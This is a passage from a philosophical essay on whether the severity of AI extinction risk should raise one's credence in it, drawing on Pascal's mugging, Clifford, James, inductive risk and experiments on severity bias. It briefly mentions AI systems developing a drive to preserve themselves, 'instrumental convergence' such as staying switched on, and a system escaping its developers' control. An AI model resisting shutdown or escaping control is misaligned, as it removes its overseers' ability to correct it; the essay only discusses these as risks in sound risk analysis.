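People can act on the stakes without anything like Pascal's odds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, explains why he agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman set up shortly after winning a Fields Medal. Gowers is no expert on AI and was less alarmed than Tsimerman. He agreed because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes are so high that he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he reckons, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. (He is taking 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion people is 8.2 million.)

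Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. Fear kept him from looking into the question, much as the cost of an overhaul deterred Clifford's shipowner, until Gowers noticed he was avoiding it and began to read. The high stakes had the opposite effect on him from the one the critics describe, in which fear leads people to believe.

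Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that someone has studied the evidence and thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone. A safety programme would lower that chance by a tenth, to 1.8%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the programme would save 0.002 × 8.2 billion, or 16.4 million, lives in expectation. This person has a strong reason to support the programme, even though they think it at least 98% likely that no catastrophe will happen either way.

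Suppose the same person reflects on how terrible extinction would be and raises their credence to 20%, with no new evidence. The programme still lowers the probability by a tenth.

| | Credence set by the evidence | Credence raised because of the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the programme | 2% | 20% |
| Probability with the programme | 1.8% | 18% |
| Reduction, in percentage points | 0.2 | 2 |
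| Expected lives saved | 16.4 million | 164 million |

The programme now looks ten times as good, though nothing about AI or the programme has changed. This person has counted the stakes twice, first as the 8.2 billion lives in the calculation and again in the probability. The mistake could lead to a worse choice. If the same money could certainly save 50 million people from infectious disease, fighting disease would have the higher expected value at a 2% credence, but the AI programme would appear better at 20%. On the 2% estimate, the only one that the evidence supports, choosing the AI programme would save 33.6 million fewer lives in expectation.

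Expected value reasoning therefore rules out raising a credence because of the stakes. Acquiring an unsupported belief might still be useful, as it was for Clifford under threat from extraterrestrials, but working out whether it would be useful requires the credence the evidence supports.

Jeffrey finds a related fault in the minimax rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst possible risk is smallest. The statistician Abraham Wald had shown that following this rule usually amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities, as if a malevolent Nature had picked them to harm the chooser most. Jeffrey objects that this presupposes "great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes". Raising a credence because extinction would be dreadful presupposes the same thing. Jeffrey allows that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody has explained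 when. Bostrom rejects the similar rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. He says it would have us all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow", since nobody can rule out extinction completely.

### Whether the number needs evidence

Critics can accept all of this and raise the same objection to the probability assigned to catastrophe. A credence of 2% isn't a belief that catastrophe will come, but it is still a judgment about the world that can fit the evidence well or badly. Russell concedes this when he says that the scientist must believe an idea has some chance of being true. He thinks there is "probably sufficient evidence" for that belief. In 2026, Gold and others disputed whether there is enough evidence for any particular credence in AI catastrophe.

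Rudner objected to the idea that scientists should only assign probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of *p* has simply accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that one either. Jeffrey has a point, because a person can be slightly worried about a lump without holding any opinion about the correct degree of worry. But this doesn't make the worry reasonable. Jeffrey acknowledged that his proposal depends on a satisfactory theory of how strongly given evidence supports a hypothesis, and that such difficulties "may be fatal" to the proposal.

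With AI, the evidence is so loose that it is hard to check whether one has kept the stakes out of one's credence. The same arguments might reasonably lead one person to a credence of 0.2% in catastrophe and another to 2%. That tenfold difference in credence makes a tenfold difference in expected lives, as large as the one that double counting produced in the example. Someone whose fear has moved their credence from 0.2% to 2% may have no way of noticing, since both figures seem to fit what they have read.

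One answer is to give a range of probabilities. Suppose the evidence only supports a credence between 0.1% and 10%, and a programme would again cut the probability by a tenth. The programme would then save between 820,000 and 82 million lives in expectation. It is the better choice anywhere in the range if the same money could save only 500,000 people elsewhere, and the worse choice if the money could save 100 million. If the alternative would save a number between 820,000 and 82 million, the range doesn't settle which is better. Someone who then acts on the top of the range because extinction would be so bad is again letting the stakes influence the probability they use.

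The ends of a range need evidence too. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue and has Pascal try this defence. He puts the chance that the mugger will deliver somewhere between just above zero and one in 10 quadrillion. When the mugger asks for a definite lower figure, Pascal refuses, because whatever figure he names, the mugger can promise a reward so large that the chance of delivering it is lower still. He is right to refuse, but a range for AI catastrophe that reached almost to zero would give no guidance.

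Another answer is that people who do nothing also rely on an estimate. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, writes that when philosophers dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they are confident that the risk is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. Suppose the programme costs as much as saving a million lives by other means. A person who compares expected lives should turn it down only if their credence in extinction is below 1 million ÷ (0.1 × 8.2 billion), or about 0.12%, and a credence that low needs evidence as much as a credence of 2% does.

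This answer has a limit, because we cannot infer from people's inaction that their credence is below 0.12%. Russell's traveller took the left-hand road without believing it was the correct one, and people who do nothing may not be comparing expected lives at all. For example, a government might have a rule against spending public money on unprecedented dangers. The rule would protect it from many muggers, but a government following it in 1944 would have ignored nuclear weapons. People who answer Chappell's question at least have to say whether they are relying on a low estimate or on such a rule.

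Bostrom adds a reason to distrust very low estimates. The chance that an analysis contains a serious error can be far greater than the probability of disaster it estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being badly wrong, in which case the risk is 10%. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possible error. The same reasoning should lower very high estimates, because an argument for near-certain doom may also contain a mistake.

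None of this supplies the missing evidence, but some decisions need less evidence than others. In Jeffrey's example, looking for knowledge that may be unobtainable is worthwhile even with a 0.001 chance of success, if finding it would be worth 1,000 times the effort of looking. Investigating whether AI is dangerous requires giving up far less than halting its development, so investigating is sensible even for someone who thinks the danger is too unlikely to justify a halt.

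### The chance of making a difference

Even a well-founded credence in catastrophe would not show that a particular person should work on preventing it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, and he answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%. That 50% chance is no reason to give him your wallet, since he almost certainly cannot affect the coin.

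The probability that matters is therefore the probability of making a difference. Brennan and Häggström both answered the comparison with Pascal by saying that the probability of catastrophe isn't tiny. If Thornley is right, which the story makes hard to deny, their answer is incomplete, because they also need to show that the efforts they support have a reasonable chance of preventing the catastrophe. Gowers's calculation is incomplete in the same way, because he multiplies the world's population by a reduction in risk that mathematicians may not achieve.

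Thornley thinks the chance is high enough, because the future of AI is still unsettled and almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. Those connections are some evidence that a message could reach powerful people, but hardly any evidence that they would act on it. One person's chance of making a difference may be very small even if the whole effort is worthwhile. If 10,000 people contribute equally to the programme that lowers the probability from 2% to 1.8%, each lowers it by one in five million and saves 1,640 lives in expectation. Voters in a large election may have a similarly small chance of changing the result, and few people regard voting as a mugging. But a voter can roughly estimate the odds from polls and the size of the electorate, while a safety researcher has much less evidence to use.

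One reader who agreed with Thornley's main point objected that small chances of averting doom come with small chances of causing it. The reader thought most people in the field believe that some respected projects are making catastrophe more likely, but disagree about which ones. Hiller and Hasan use a similar idea to argue that Pascal need not give his wallet to a mugger who promises him a huge reward. For all Pascal knows, there are unseen muggers who would reward him just as richly for keeping it, so he can discount the offer.

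Those possibilities cancel only if they are equally likely, and for a real programme the evidence may favour one over the other. Suppose the programme has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 0.2 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls from 16.4 million lives to 3.28 million. If the chances are reversed, the programme leads to an expected loss of 3.28 million lives, and that loss grows with the number of people at risk.

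## Whether stakes can be kept out of belief, and whether they should be

The argument that people can act on expected value without believing in catastrophe assumes that someone can work for years to prevent an AI catastrophe they consider 2% likely, thinking about it every working day, without their estimate drifting. Clifford and James, despite their disagreements, both gave reasons to doubt that assumption.

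### Acting on a danger for years

According to Clifford, a belief that doesn't influence what a person does is not really a belief. One that isn't acted on immediately can still guide later actions, and meanwhile it makes similar beliefs easier to accept and weakens others. It lays "a stealthy train in our inmost thoughts" that may one day explode into action. He also doubts that someone who is convinced of a belief, or merely wishes to hold it, can investigate it fairly.

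That last point applies to people who claim no conviction. A safety researcher with a credence of 2% may have a salary, friends and a sense of purpose tied to work that would be hard to justify at 0.01%. Pascal relied on a related effect when he told his listener to start by taking holy water and let belief follow. Years of behaving as if the danger were real could also produce belief in AI safety researchers, even though they didn't take the job to acquire it.

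James ties belief and action together more tightly. "Belief is measured by action," he writes in a footnote, so anyone who forbids us to believe a religion also forbids us to act as we would if we believed it. He allows for degrees of belief and finds "some believing tendency wherever there is willingness to act at all". A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis believes in it to that extent. By this measure, someone who gives up a career to prevent AI catastrophe believes in it a good deal, whatever probability they give.

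We can infer how strongly someone believes something from their actions only if we also know what they stand to gain or lose. In Jeffrey's example, a skater stays off the ice when the water is deep and goes out when it is shallow, though equally confident in both cases that the ice will hold. Anyone judging by behaviour alone would think the skater had changed their mind about the ice. Likewise, a chemist might spend a year working on an ordinary hypothesis because they strongly believe it, or on one they only weakly believe because it would be very valuable if true.

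James also had more faith than Clifford in committed investigators. He calls the man with no interest in the result "the warranted incapable, the positive fool". The best investigator, in his view, badly wants one side to win but is just as afraid of being deceived. He says scientists have turned that fear into a method of verification. This describes chemistry well, since an experiment can fail however much the chemist wants it to succeed. Researchers can test claims about today's AI models in the same way. But nobody can run the experiment that would show whether a future system will kill everyone, so evidence does much less to correct a researcher's hopes and fears about that question.

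### Experiments on severity and probability

Psychologists have tested whether people judge an outcome more probable because it is worse. This is hard to test with real events because severe ones are usually rarer than mild ones. In *Estimating the probability of negative events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) therefore showed all participants the same pictures of an imaginary orchard. Each picture was a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count quickly, in which one colour stood for trees with bad apples. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others that they were only sour. Everyone estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple at random.

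The people who read about poison gave higher estimates in all three experiments, which had 73, 100 and 227 participants. The second experiment repeated the first exactly, and the third used new colours and proportions. But the effect was small. Severity accounted for about 9% of the variation that other factors left unexplained in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third.

Harris and colleagues suspected that people were guarding against the worse mistake. If the farmer underestimates the danger, his daughter may die, whereas overestimating it does him little harm. This reasoning makes sense only if he can still do something about the danger. In a further experiment, everyone read that the bad apples were poisonous. One group also read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and wanted their estimate, while the other read that he had no options left.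 The first group gave higher estimates. Similarly, people thought debris falling from air force training flights was more likely to hit land when the land was a crowded town than when it was a wasteland, but only if the air force could still train elsewhere.

AI catastrophe would be severe, and most people who warn about it think someone can still prevent it, so it has both features that raised estimates in these experiments. But a person who gives a worried father a high estimate may be advising him to be careful without believing it.

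A later set of experiments gave less consistent results. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) asked 200 people on a London campus about a game in which a player draws one of six counters from a bag, puts it back, and does this four times. In one version, the player would lose £5 by drawing the single red counter at least once. People judging that version put the chance of this at 45.7% on average, compared with 37.2% among those judging a version with no money involved. An online experiment with 389 people, using dice and a container of toxic chemicals, also found higher estimates for worse outcomes. But when the researchers repeated the £5 game with clearer instructions, severity made no overall difference among the 189 people whose answers they kept.

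The wish to guard against a costly mistake explains the £5 result less well than it explains the orchard, because the players had no decision to make about the draw. The correct probability is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, so the people thinking about a loss came closer to the truth. But they had no better evidence than the others, and if the bag had held more counters, the same upward shift could have moved their estimates further from the truth.

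Professional forecasters also let severity affect the likelihoods they communicate. Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024), in *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, ran two studies with a total of 363 forecasters from Southeast Asia. The forecasters read the numerical probability of a weather-related harm and issued a warning by choosing a cell in a grid, with columns for severity and rows for likelihood. Although they could show severity separately, they tended to choose a higher likelihood row for severe harms than for minor ones with the same stated probability. In the main study, the effect appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines, while the pilot had found it in the Philippines but not in Indonesia.

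These forecasters had the correct probability, so the result shows what they told the public, not necessarily what they believed. They may have feared that people would not take enough care. But someone who takes such a warning literally, and then allows for the severity of the storm, will count the stakes twice, even though the forecaster made no mistake about the probability. The same could happen to someone who hears an AI researcher's P(doom), if the researcher chose the number partly to get people to act.

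No one has used these methods to measure how much fear changes estimates of AI catastrophe. A shift of a few percentage points would hardly matter to someone who starts at 40%, but it would multiply an estimate of 2% several times.

### Motives to disbelieve

Fear can also make people miss a danger. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, had 1,714 people identify patterns in five experiments. Some patterns could bring an electric shock or a loss of money, and people were less likely to identify those correctly. This tendency was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous, and paying people for accuracy reduced it only when extra effort could make the patterns clearer. Engelmann and colleagues found no such effect when people stood to gain money, which suggests that participants were avoiding an unpleasant thought.

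This is hard to reconcile with the orchard experiments. It may matter that the orchard threatened an imaginary child while the shocks threatened the participants themselves, but people playing for £5 of their own did not become more hopeful about keeping it. Psychologists cannot yet say whether a frightened person will overestimate or underestimate the danger from AI. But the evidence on AI catastrophe is ambiguous, and extra effort often fails to make it clearer, so wishful thinking could easily influence what people believe about it.

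Money and convenience also discourage belief. James observed that "we disbelieve all facts and theories for which we have no use". A leading biologist had told him that even if telepathy were real, scientists should unite to conceal it, because it would upset the assumptions they needed for their work. People who run AI companies also have little use for the theory that their products could kill everyone. Anyone who doubts a safety researcher's estimate because of the researcher's salary has the same reason to doubt the reassurances of a developer who profits from AI, though a financial motive doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

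Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates. He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics. They fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool its users can always switch off and another that expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

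Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. One of these is "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Of the participants, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

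Participants' beliefs also correlated with what they wanted. Those who thought nobody should ever build AI better than the best human scientists mostly rejected the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, rating their agreement at 1.8 out of 5 on average. Those who wanted such AI soon averaged 3.4. Clifford would have expected this, but the survey can't show whether the wishes came before the beliefs.

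Each participant also read one of four passages, including a vivid account of the near future and a magazine article that never mentioned extinction. None of the passages changed opinions much. If frightening stories easily created belief, the vivid account should have had a larger effect than the others. But only 87 people got past this stage, too few to detect a modest effect.

Field did not vary how bad the outcome would be, so none of this separates evidence from stakes. An experiment modelled on the orchard could do so. Researchers would give all the experts the same evidence that a system might escape its developers' control, tell half that an escape would bankrupt a company and the other half that it would kill everyone, and compare their estimates of the chance of escape.

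### How much evidence is enough

Someone who keeps the stakes out of their credence still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on evidence that does not prove it "inductive risk". Rudner's argument with Jeffrey was about this risk. The philosopher P. D. Magnus finds the same concern in James, and has named a thesis after James, Rudner and the philosopher Heather Douglas. The thesis is that judging a matter of fact involves trading one kind of error against another, so the judgment depends on how bad each error would be.

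Several remarks in James's essay support this reading. Where little depends on a question, as with theories of X-rays in 1896, he would wait for more evidence. Law courts can't wait, so they have to decide on the best evidence available. In religion, he claims the right to choose which error to risk because his "own stake is important enough". How he balances the duties to gain truth and to avoid error therefore depends partly on what he stands to lose.

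Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms and courts. Emergency doctors try hard not to miss a heart attack, so they accept a great many false alarms. Courts try hard not to convict innocent people, so they let some guilty ones go. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *M* the cost of failing to act on it if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

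*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as keeping a healthy patient in for tests, the doctor should order tests whenever the probability of a heart attack is above 1 ÷ 100, or 1%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. (Both ratios are illustrative.) How bad each error is determines the threshold for acting, but it doesn't affect how probable the heart attack or the guilt is. A juror who votes to acquit because the probability of guilt is only 80% still thinks the defendant is probably guilty.

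Clifford never says how much evidence is sufficient, but he too lets the stakes affect it. He first explains that the shipowner was wrong because his belief "was of great importance to other men", and later extends the rule to trivial beliefs. A man alone on a pond might reasonably trust a rowing boat after a quick look, but a shipowner would need more than that to call a ship safe for a crowd of emigrants. An evidentialist can accept this because the high stakes increase the amount of evidence a person needs and don't substitute for it.

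### The *Challenger* and the low bar

The philosopher Huw Price offers "big bang, low bar" as a slogan for risk management. The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering and a distraction from present harms.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management later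 said it had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Even if the managers were only somewhat unsure which figure was right, they had good reason to postpone the launch.

For AI, Price suggests a much lower bar. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats this as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction means 820 expected deaths. The bar is therefore reasonable for deciding whether to pay for research, if the research is sure to remove the danger and costs less than saving 820 people by other means. It would be far too low for deciding whether to halt AI development.

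Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a fair objection, since the principle could forbid almost anything if someone claimed that a large enough disaster might follow. He answers first that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, which leads back to the dispute over whether those probabilities have any basis. His second answer is to rely on people with relevant expertise. This rules out the mugger, who has none, but it helps less with AI, where he acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. He adds that Boisjoly had no large statistical trials to rely on either. But Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet designed the kind of AI that people fear most.

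The probability that justifies investigating a danger can be much lower than the probability that justifies believing in it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in 10,000 is a thousand times above Price's bar for investigation and ought to want the question studied, but is also 99.99% sure that it won't happen.

Price also recommends being sceptical of people who dismiss the danger, including experts. He is right if he means that they need very strong evidence before the rest of us can safely ignore the danger. But high stakes do not make their arguments less likely to be sound. An argument that AI systems will stay under human control is equally good whether losing control would kill ten people or everyone.

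### Developers, alarmists and the cost of precautions

The head of an AI company could reason as Clifford's shipowner did. She is about to release a powerful new model and has heard doubts about its safety, but testing it properly would take months and cost a great deal. She reminds herself that earlier models did no serious harm, that her engineers are conscientious, and that the model will help many people. She then releases it, sincerely believing it is safe. Her evidence may be worse than the shipowner's, because his ship had made the same kind of voyage before, whereas a more capable model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

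Clifford holds that either the inquiry already made can answer such a doubt, or the doubt shows the inquiry was incomplete. The executive should be able to point to the test that answers each doubt, and if she can't, she should run one. She may protest that her competitors leave her no time. Clifford imagines a busy man who says he has no time to study a question, and replies, "Then he should have no time to believe." She could still release the model while admitting she does not know whether it is safe, but that would be much harder to explain to the people it might harm.

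The same rule applies to the people who accuse her. The agitators in Clifford's second story acted on a mistaken opinion by publishing charges against named citizens and trying to damage their careers. Anyone who publicly accuses a particular developer of risking everyone's life owes that developer a fair look at the evidence, even if the accusation turns out to be true. A reader who has been too busy to study either side's case has no right to be sure that one of them is correct.

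Sceptics about AI catastrophe can add that precautions harm people too. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that when a possibility is frightening enough, people stop considering how probable it is. They then exaggerate the benefits of preventing it, and so overreact in harmful ways. Someone could do this without an inflated credence, by putting the chance of catastrophe at exactly what the evidence supports and then ignoring that figure when deciding what to do. Field, who is worried about AI, also accepts that undue alarm could lead to missed opportunities.

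The burden of proof therefore depends on what someone is proposing. Price places it on those who would set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it could kill everyone. But he also notes that in criminal trials the heavier burden falls on the prosecution, because a wrongful conviction harms an innocent person. Suppose that halting AI development would do as much harm as 100 million deaths, through lost treatments and economic growth. Even if the halt were certain to prevent extinction, it would do more good than harm only if the probability of extinction without it were above 100 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 1.2%. Anyone calling for the halt has to produce evidence that the probability is that high, and anyone calling for unrestricted development has to produce evidence that it is lower.

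The farmer with the poisoned orchard faces a similar choice, because Harris and colleagues told their participants that the electric fence might hurt his daughter. Suppose she has a 0.5% chance of eating a poisonous apple without the fence. The fence would remove that risk but has a 1% chance of killing her. If fear leads him to overestimate the danger from the apples as 2%, he will build the fence and double the risk to her life.
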